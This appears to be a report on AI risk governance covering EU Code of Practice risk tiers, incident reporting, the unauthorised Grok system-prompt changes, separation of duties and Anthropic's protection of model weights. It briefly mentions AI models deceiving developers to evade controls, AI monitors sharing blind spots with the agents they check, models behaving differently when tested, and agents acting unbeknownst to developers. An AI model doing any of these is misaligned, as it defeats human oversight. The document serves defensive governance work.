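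Signatories therefore have to add a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is reasonable because a false alarm mainly wastes the developer's time and money, whereas a missed danger harms outsiders.

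Risk estimates can be in words or numbers. A developer may call a risk "moderate", or combine "unlikely" with "high impact". OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for three of the four specified risks, leaving out manipulation, but its framework contains no estimates. The framework does give figures for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. California's SB 53 uses similar figures but also counts people who are seriously injured.

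A per-incident threshold suits bombs or epidemics better than cybercrime. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate attacks that each cost $2 million, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such figure and refers to harm that can spread at scale. OpenAI could still count the 1,000 attacks, because its definition "includes" single large incidents but isn't limited to them. However, a team under pressure to release might well treat the figure as the only criterion.

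### Setting tiers and deciding on acceptance

Signatories use risk tiers to turn the analysis into a decision rule. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

OpenAI's three tiers for cyber offence rise with how much of the attacker's work the model does. A tier 1 model offers roughly what anyone could find in public sources, or gives material help to attackers who use known methods. A tier 2 model lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

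A developer must always have one tier that its models have not reached, so a developer with a tier 3 model would need to define a tier 4. The requirement is useful because a company could otherwise reach the top of its own scale and have no rule for its next model.

Signatories also commit to describing in their framework which safeguards each tier would require and when they expect to reach the next tier. OpenAI's public text includes neither. OpenAI describes this text as a summary, and the AI Office is entitled to the unredacted version, which may contain both. But a hospital cannot learn from the published framework what OpenAI changes when a model moves from tier 1 to tier 2.

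The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may continue with development, release or use only if they are. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. The company also records why it considers a risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For cyber offence, a hypothetical approval might depend on only vetted security firms having access to the model's strongest features. If the sales department later wanted to offer those features to everyone, it could see from the record that the approval would no longer apply.

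### Safeguards and reassessment

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Samwald and colleagues suggest measures such as filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. Staged access is especially helpful against cyber offence because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A developer can give trusted companies time to find and repair flaws before a wider group of users can look for them.

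The developer reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which is close to the distinction between residual and inherent risk. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, although five samples can easily miss a rare failure.

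OpenAI's information security programme underlies these safeguards. It protects model weights, training data and customer data, and OpenAI describes it as aligned with ISO 27001. The programme cannot replace the tiers, however, because a customer can misuse a model without breaching OpenAI's security.

Developers have to repeat lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life. They can define these points by time, computing power, stage of development or access to new tools. If they deliberately change a released model in a way that undermines its original approval, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. For example, an agent that gains permission to run code for several hours may complete attacks it previously had to abandon. Serious incidents and near misses can also require a new assessment.

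For its most capable models, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access are all unchanged. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company promises to check every six months to "determine whether" an update is needed, and considers none necessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed. The word "materially" lets OpenAI decide that a change is too small to report.

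The developer must also review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is good reason to doubt it, to check whether the rules still suit its models and whether it has followed them. OpenAI commits to this annual review and to a remediation plan if it finds that it has departed from its rules. These steps are the "check" and "act" parts of an ISO management system, applied to systemic risk. Companies that already run internal audits under ISO 27001 can use the same calendar and method of tracking corrections, but they need reviewers who understand the model tests.

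### Who is responsible

Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility among five levels of the company: the board in its supervisory role, executive management, operational teams and, if the company has them, internal and external auditors. The Code then describes four jobs and an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient.

A board committee oversees the whole process. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and delegate parts of this responsibility to operational managers. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not be responsible for research or products. A head of audit or a similar person reports to the board on whether the process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

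Banks call this arrangement the three lines model, which separates the people who run risks from those who oversee them and those who audit both. The head of research can reasonably own the risk of cyber offence, because that person can delay a training run or change the model and should not be able to treat safety as another department's problem. But the head of research probably also wants to release the model, so the risk officer acts as a check. To do this, the officer needs enough staff and computing power to run separate tests, and the Code explicitly lists both among the resources the board must oversee.

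OpenAI's framework describes these responsibilities only briefly. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and a US company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for compliance in California. Important changes to the framework go to the Irish board and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The framework does not name an executive responsible for the risk of cyber offence or one who monitors that executive, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail. The Irish directors can oversee the process effectively only if they get full and timely information from the teams that train and test the models, and most of those teams are presumably in the United States.

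### Reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, developers have to track, document and report serious incidents, including those in which they only reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm. The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. This report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer has done, and the root cause analysis can follow. The developer then has to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

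| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, where feasible | Competent data protection authority |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
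| Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

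The EU Code and SB 53 also define reportable incidents differently. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that causes neither may have to be reported to the EU within five days but not to California. SB 53 also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

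Suppose a developer learns on a Monday morning that its agent has broken into a French retailer's systems and copied customer records. If the retailer learned of the breach at the same time, it has until Thursday morning to notify the French data protection authority. The developer has until Saturday to report to the AI Office, and may have to work out whether it also has a GDPR duty. In California, the developer may have nothing to report if nobody was hurt. A developer can prepare by using a single form to collect the facts once, then applying each law's test separately.

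OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. This makes sense because shutting out an intruder takes different skills from investigating why a model ignored its instructions. However, the agent in the example would fall under both plans, since it misbehaved as a model and also broke into a computer system. If each team assumes the other is dealing with the authorities, the developer could miss the deadline. OpenAI's framework does not specify who takes charge in such a case.

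The summer's incidents show a further weakness. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline does not help with an incident the developer has not noticed, because it starts only when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI lists notification by the press or by regulators among the ways it may learn of an incident, which is sensible as a last resort but means that outsiders have found the problem first.

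### Compared with a data protection impact assessment

The basic steps of this procedure resemble those of a data protection impact assessment. However, an impact assessment protects people whose data the company processes, and the company can often estimate how many there are. A systemic risk assessment has to consider anyone the model might affect, including people who have no dealings with the developer, such as a hospital's patients. The GDPR requires an assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, even if the system is small. The duty to assess systemic risk depends mainly on how capable the model is, with computing power as a rough proxy, so a smaller model with one dangerous speciality could fall outside it.

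Uncertainty is harder to handle for systemic risks. A team can check a sample of conversations to estimate how many names a privacy filter misses, but no comparable sample exists for attacks that criminals have not yet attempted with an unreleased model. The Code addresses this uncertainty with the safety margin and invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking.

The GDPR is stricter in one respect, because a company that expects a high risk to remain must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing personal data. Under the Code, a developer that considers the remaining risk acceptable can release its model without asking anyone. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. It may then demand changes or a withdrawal,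 but if the developer has published the weights, people will already have copies.

### Holistic judgement, manipulation and low scores

OpenAI writes that it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Critics can object that this lets a company set a limit and then decide, when a product is ready for release, that the limit does not apply. The wording of the tiers adds to this problem because people can disagree about what counts as a "reasonably hardened" target.

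OpenAI would presumably reply that test scores can mislead. A faulty test may exaggerate a model's ability, or a model may fail for a trivial reason that an attacker could easily fix. This is a convincing reason to use judgement, but it does not explain why the company that wants to sell the model should make the final decision. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by letting its own staff move a model to a higher tier on judgement alone, but requiring the agreement of someone with no stake in the release to place it lower than the tests suggest.

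OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code. Signatories may omit tiers only for risks outside the Code's list of four. Manipulation is on that list, but OpenAI calls its approach to it "exploratory" and publishes no tiers. It argues that measures such as monitoring after release may address risks like influence operations better than testing before release. That is plausible, and monitoring would probably be necessary anyway. Under the Code, signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each identified risk, which OpenAI says it currently does for the other three listed risks. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

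Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) independently rated the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they organise responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many elements were missing from the frameworks or too vague.

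Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the older industries have had decades of practice. The scores also measure what companies have written, so a developer could raise its score with a longer document without changing its practices, or score poorly because it described careful testing badly. The study appeared in December 2025, before OpenAI's new framework, so it does not show whether writing for the Code has improved the company's rules. Vague rules are still a problem because an auditor cannot establish whether a company has followed them.

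## Separation of duties: the unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

The Code of Practice separates the executives who build a model from those who monitor its risks. Much smaller decisions, such as changing a sentence in a chatbot's instructions, need the same separation. In 2025, two such changes went wrong within three months at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both were to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that the developer gives the chatbot before every conversation.

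### Two changes in three months

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them read, now included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was working as it should.

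Babuschkin was only partly right. Outsiders could find the line because the prompt was public, but one employee had been able to change what Grok told the public, and xAI acted only after users complained.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

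xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems had missed. Only the extra checks would prevent an unapproved change. The other two measures help people notice one sooner, and publication helps only if the published text is the text that Grok is actually running.

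### What remains unverified

xAI did not name the person behind the May change or explain how they got round the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" and showed one user what it presented as the added text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* rightly warns against trusting a chatbot's account of its own instructions, because it may have made it up. Platformer also pointed out that Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa, but offered no evidence that he ordered the change.

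It is also unclear whether xAI introduced the review process after February or already had one that employees could ignore. Either way, the system that put prompts online evidently accepted one in May that nobody had properly approved.

Publishing the prompts reveals only one kind of change to a chatbot. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects that xAI changed the model in another way, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such methods.

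By 21 May, Grok was again answering questions about South Africa from mainstream academic sources, so xAI had undone the change, but this is little evidence of whether the new checks would stop another one. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, which xAI blamed on a software update that had brought old instructions back into use. The incident suggests that the remedies were too narrow, because a change elsewhere in the software had a similar effect. xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised, so the incident does not show that anyone evaded the review again.

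### Propose, approve, deploy and audit

Three controls in NIST's catalogue fit the Grok case closely. AC-5 requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and to set access rights accordingly. CM-3 requires it to decide which kinds of change need approval, review each proposed change for its effects on security and privacy, and record the decision. CM-5 requires it to restrict who can make changes. The other two controls depend on CM-5, because requiring a reviewer achieves little if the author of a change can still edit the live system.

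Suppose an engineer wants a chatbot to stop giving outdated election dates. She proposes a new line for the system prompt and states her reason. A colleague from another team reads it, checks the results of a test run and approves it. The software then stores a digital fingerprint of the approved text, and the deployment system accepts only text that matches it. NIST recommends this kind of check to prevent changes between review and release. Later, an auditor who had no part in the change confirms that someone other than its author approved each live prompt.

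The software has to enforce the rule that nobody approves their own work. NIST describes automated mechanisms that block a change until it is approved. It also describes a stricter option called dual authorisation, or two-person control, in which two people with the skill to judge whether the change is correct must approve and implement it. NIST suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder.

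Enforced approval would probably have stopped the February change, because the employee seems to have acted in good faith and a colleague might well have objected. The May change is harder to judge. If the person had administrator rights over the review system, a second reviewer would not have helped, and xAI would have needed to remove those rights.

Emergencies need a different rule because a second person may not be available at 3 a.m. A developer can let the on-call engineer restore the last approved prompt without a second person's approval, but not write a new one. This emergency access should expire automatically, and using it should alert a manager and lead to a review the next working day. NIST makes a similar exception to two-person approval for audit records when public safety depends on an immediate response.

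An investigation also depends on a log that the prompt system's administrators can read but not edit. NIST's options for protecting the log include storing it on a physically separate system, writing it to media that nobody can overwrite, and requiring two people to approve any deletion.

### Which duties to keep apart

NIST lets each organisation decide which duties to separate. The table below shows a proposed division of six duties at a model developer. "Separate" marks pairs of duties that the same person or team should not hold.

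| | Evaluating | Setting thresholds | Approving release | Withdrawing a model | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Separate | Separate | Separate | May combine | Separate |
| Evaluating | | May combine if thresholds are fixed before testing | Separate | May combine | Separate |
| Setting thresholds | | | Separate | May combine | Separate |
| Approving release | | | | May combine if others can also withdraw | Separate |
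| Withdrawing a model | | | | | Separate |

The people who train a model will test it as they work, but another team should run the tests that determine whether it is released. Someone who both sets the risk thresholds and approves releases could loosen a threshold to get a product released. Auditors should have none of these other duties, in line with ISO's rule that auditors be independent.

It makes sense to require two people to release a model but only one to withdraw it, because a mistaken withdrawal usually does less harm than a mistaken release. A careless or angry employee could misuse this power, so a second person should review each withdrawal within hours, and putting the model back online should require the usual approval.

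Separation of duties is weaker when everyone involved takes orders from the same person. A chief executive who wants a political instruction in the prompt can tell one employee to write it and another to approve it. This would still leave a record, and either employee might refuse, but the control works much better against a lone employee than against the head of the company.

### Plain text that works like code

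A system prompt needs the same change control as code because a new line can affect every conversation at once. A company might still let many employees edit it because it looks like ordinary text, such as a help page.

Testing a prompt is in some ways harder than testing code. A faulty program often crashes, but a model with a bad instruction still produces fluent answers, so someone has to check their content. The test questions also have to cover topics unrelated to the change. A few questions about baseball would probably have exposed the May modification before release.

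Changing a model's instructions can also affect its answers on related subjects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the established number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder considers this a possible side effect of the previous day's change, although xAI did not confirm a link. NIST's control CM-4 requires organizations to analyze how a change could affect security and privacy before they implement it. A model developer also has to analyze how the change could affect what the model tells people.

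Long prompts are harder to review. According to Platformer, Drew Breunig examined a 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude and found many short additions that fixed problems discovered after release. A reviewer who sees only the latest addition may miss a conflict with an instruction thousands of words earlier, so the reviewer needs to see the whole prompt and the test results. The same review process should cover filters and further training, which can also change the model's answers.

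### When one model writes and reviews

Two-person control assumes that the second person might notice what the first one missed. This assumption is weaker when a change is written and reviewed by copies of the same AI model. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026). They warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check. A second copy of Claude may still catch careless errors, but a developer should not count it as an independent approver. A model from another company would probably be more independent, although models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

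Human reviewers are more independent but cannot read everything. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These checks on past agent activity are separate from the review of code before it enters the codebase, but they show how little human attention is available for the amount of work agents produce.

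A developer therefore has to reserve human attention for the most important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still make the important go/no-go decisions. They propose that each developer publish or report a list of decisions it will not delegate to agents, such as starting large training runs or deploying a model internally. They also worry that a human approver with too much to read will accept whatever the agents propose.

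A developer can measure this by planting known flaws. If it hides 200 of them among ordinary changes and 30 get past both the AI and the human reviewers, the miss rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. US airports test their security screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray screens. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. They also write that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers at AI developers.

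### Duties with no publicly named owner

Even a well-designed division of duties fails if nobody is responsible for one of them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Oxford and SaferAI and two independent authors, looks for such gaps at developers that let AI agents write and run code internally. It uses three hazard analysis methods designed for systems in which accidents can happen without any single part failing.

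The researchers had no access to a real company, so they modelled a generic developer based on laws and on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, checks whether a planned system assigns every responsibility and gives the people responsible the feedback they need. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis then looks for instructions that could cause harm because they are missing, wrong or late. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method examines how normal variations in daily work could combine to cause a failure.

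The first method turned up four tasks that the public documents describe without saying who carries them out:

- keeping access policies up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

Outsiders should be able to check who prepares the risk assessments and summaries, because these correspond to legal duties, including under California's SB 53. Carlucci and colleagues also found a named role, a senior safety officer, that can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no named role with the authority to reduce a model's use. A cautious developer would want the opposite, since withdrawing a model should be easier than releasing it.

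Requiring several signatures to stop an agent could create the danger that separation of duties is meant to reduce. In one scenario, the oversight team correctly decides to stop an agent, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that the agent has already done the damage.

The third method produced a finding about code review, where an agent usually submits its code together with an explanation of what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues expect even careful reviewers to look for confirmation of that explanation and so judge the code less independently. A developer could have reviewers write down what the code does before they open the explanation, at least for sensitive changes. The researchers also describe how exceptions to access rules can accumulate while the number of changes grows and the review requirements stay the same. Each exception may be sensible, but together they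 weaken several controls at once. An expiry date on every exception would limit this.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. A duty without a publicly named owner may well have one inside the company. Other analysts could have drawn the system differently, and a language model suggested some of the scenarios. The third method is designed for observing real work, which the researchers could not do. They also did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. The findings are therefore a stronger reason to ask developers to disclose more than to conclude that they are badly run. A developer could publish a job title and a deputy for each duty without revealing how its security works.

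### Small and fast teams

NIST lets each organisation choose which changes need two-person approval, so developers can apply stricter procedures to riskier changes. If every change had to go through the same procedure, startups could fairly object that they do not have enough people, and larger developers that waiting for approval slows them down while their competitors release new models.

Suppose a developer makes 100 prompt changes a week. If two people each spend half an hour on every change, review takes 100 hours. The developer could instead have one colleague spend five minutes on each of 80 minor corrections and half an hour on each of 15 other changes. Two reviewers would each spend an hour on each of the remaining five, which affect safety rules, politics or named people. Review would then take about 24 hours, and the riskiest changes would get twice as much reviewer time.

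The saving depends on sorting changes correctly, so the person who proposes a change should not decide its category. The employee in the February incident thought the new line would help and might have called it minor. Software can send any change that mentions a public figure to the strictest category. Reviewers can move other changes to a stricter category on their own but need a second opinion to move them to a less strict one.

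A company with three employees cannot give six duties to six people, but it can still make sure that nobody approves their own change, send a copy of the log to an outside director, and pay an external specialist to evaluate a model before a major release. If even these steps would delay a release too much, the company should at least limit how many people can use the new version until someone else has checked it.

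## Security controls: how Anthropic protects model weights

xAI could restore Grok's old prompt within hours, but a developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model. Anthropic therefore applies some of its strictest access rules to its model weights. In May 2025 it put a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) into force with the release of Claude Opus 4. Half of the standard deals with misuse by customers, for example through filters that block help with biological weapons. The other half requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

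According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, the standard for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filters work only while the weights are secure, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

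### Why weights are hard to protect

A bank can cancel stolen card numbers and a website can reset stolen passwords, but a developer cannot disable a stolen model. Training takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, and most of the result is stored in the weights. A thief who copies that one set of files gets the benefit of the training and only has to pay for the hardware to run the model.

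Anthropic cannot completely isolate its model weights, because researchers use them to test and further train the model, and servers must load them to answer customers. Some of these servers belong to other companies, which Anthropic requires to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protection against their own staff.

A developer can reduce the problem by letting researchers use a model without access to its files. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described research tools that give no direct access to the weights. It later considered going further with a pilot in which all work with its models, including training, would go through an interface that never exposes the files. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists this idea among candidates from February 2026, but the company chose two other projects in April.

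### Controls along the path of an attack

Anthropic says it protects model weights with more than 100 security controls that combine prevention with detection. A hypothetical attack shows how the main controls work together. A criminal group that wants a new model's weights sends an Anthropic researcher a malicious program disguised as a conference schedule.

Anthropic uses allow-listing, a preventive control that lets researchers' laptops run only approved software. It also uses a detective control, software that monitors each device for suspicious behaviour. The company claims only that together these controls block "less sophisticated malware". Allow-listing would still let an approved program with a security flaw run.

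The group then hides malicious code in a free software library that Anthropic's engineers use. The preventive control here is change management. Anthropic scans outside software for known flaws and requires additional reviews for some changes to the code around its weights and security systems. Each change to that code carries a cryptographic signature, and a named team owns each critical part. The signatures are also a detective control, because investigators can use them to trace a bad change to the account that made it. To save time, Anthropic has Claude help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Limiting Claude to such changes makes sense because it may not be an independent reviewer of code it wrote.

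If attackers take over a researcher's account, two-party authorisation means that they cannot open the model weights with that account alone. The researcher has to confirm each request with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment. The permission expires automatically. This control is mainly preventive, but it also makes detection easier because the security team has fewer open sessions to watch. An intruder could still wait for the researcher's next genuine request and use the access that a colleague approves.

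Monitoring is the detective control for intruders who get this far. Anthropic collects records of security events in one place, and unusual activity sets off an alarm. The company also sets traps for intruders, and in 2024 it planned to include fake model weights among them. Such a decoy should cause few false alarms because no employee has a reason to open it. If an alarm is genuine, the security team can cut the connection, withdraw the account's rights and rebuild the affected machines. These corrective controls have to work before the intruder finishes copying the weights.

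An incident in April 2026 shows how much stopping unauthorized access depends on detecting it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They could use the models but did not get the weights. Anthropic acted quickly, shutting them out within 90 minutes of learning about the access, but it had been open for several weeks and Anthropic found out only through an outside tip.

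### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

Many of these controls are standard at companies that take security seriously. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which is less common. Weights are very large files, so slowing the transfer gives the security team time to notice a theft and stop it.

A file of *S* bytes takes 8*S*/*B* seconds to copy at *B* bits per second. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, an intruder needs 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) to copy them at 1 gigabit per second, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. These figures are illustrative and do not describe Anthropic's models or bandwidth limits.

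| Illustrative case | Data to copy | Total outbound speed | Time for a full copy | Share copied in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast connection | 2 TB | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 45% |
| Limited connection | 2 TB | 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 0.45% |
| Limited connection, weights compressed to a quarter | 0.5 TB | 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 1.8% |
| Ten connections with separate limits, compressed weights | 0.5 TB | 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 18% |

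With the fast connection, an intruder can copy the whole file overnight. With the limit, an intruder who is stopped after two hours has less than 1% of the file, which is not enough to run the model. But the last two rows show how quickly this advantage can shrink. A thief may accept a somewhat worse model to get a smaller file, and ten separately limited connections are together ten times as fast as one. A developer therefore has to limit the total flow across all connections, and base that limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

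The limit is preventive because it slows theft, and it helps detection because a large transfer stands out. Anthropic reports that introducing it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved detection and response. But the limit only delays theft, and an intruder who stayed unnoticed for three weeks could copy all 2 terabytes even at 10 megabits per second.

In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on the rate of outbound data "preliminary". By August 2026, it had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The block complements the rate limits by restricting where data can go. Neither measure prevents someone from physically removing a disk. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added physical security at data centres to its goals because it is building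 more of its own.

### Which attackers the standard covers

ASL-3 security controls are meant to protect model weights from hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some employees. They are also meant to stop state-sponsored hackers who use broad methods that do not single out Anthropic. They are not meant to stop states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack using unknown software flaws.

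Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time. "Sophisticated" therefore describes a person's access rather than their skill, and it includes an ordinary researcher who can request access to the weights. Anthropic requires two-party authorisation for these requests but does not claim that this control is strong enough against sophisticated insiders.

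Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the standard. Critics can reasonably object that a company should not lower a requirement just before having to meet it.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was concerned that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards, and it considered this more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk.

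The point about jailbreaks is plausible, but the argument from small numbers is weak. A single employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix this the way it can fix a jailbreak. Small individual chances also add up across many people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people can get access and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 40 people, it falls to about 2%. This is a good reason to reduce the number of accounts with permanent access, which Anthropic says it did in 2026.

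For states, Anthropic's original reason was that further tests should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is reasonable for a threshold about people with basic scientific training, since a state weapons programme has its own experts. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, or if a state passes the stolen weights to others. In August 2026, Anthropic described its newer model Mythos as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers.

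*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use unknown flaws from the threats its controls are meant to stop. In 2025, the company said that its models did not warrant such protection. It now argues that no leading developer, itself included, can reliably stop these attackers. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and other measures close off other ways to get a model without safeguards.

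### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is one of the guides that Anthropic's standard refers to. It defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attackers | Closest match at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | ASL-2, the company's earlier standard |
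| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | ASL-3, without insiders who can get access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Research projects |

By this comparison, ASL-3 falls slightly short of SL3. The table compares only the attackers each standard is meant to stop, so Anthropic's actual defences could be better or worse. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

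### The policy of 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies consisted largely of if-then rules that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated what it promises to do itself from what it recommends to the industry. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It no longer lists required controls for future levels, because it found such lists too rigid.

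SL4 appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic considers roughly this level necessary for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. For automated research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. This recommendation covers people whom ASL-3 leaves out, but Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

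Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It promises to delay its most capable models only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one. This objection applies more to future models than to those under ASL-3, because Anthropic has published which attackers ASL-3 should stop.

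Anthropic now sets public goals instead of fixed requirements, and reports on its progress. It wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It publishes the goals in redacted form, so outsiders will have trouble checking the result. The company has also moved some dates. It postponed the deadline for a first study of isolated networks from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to work on more immediate improvements, and doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run models for users in isolated environments in the near future, but had not focused on the matching physical security.

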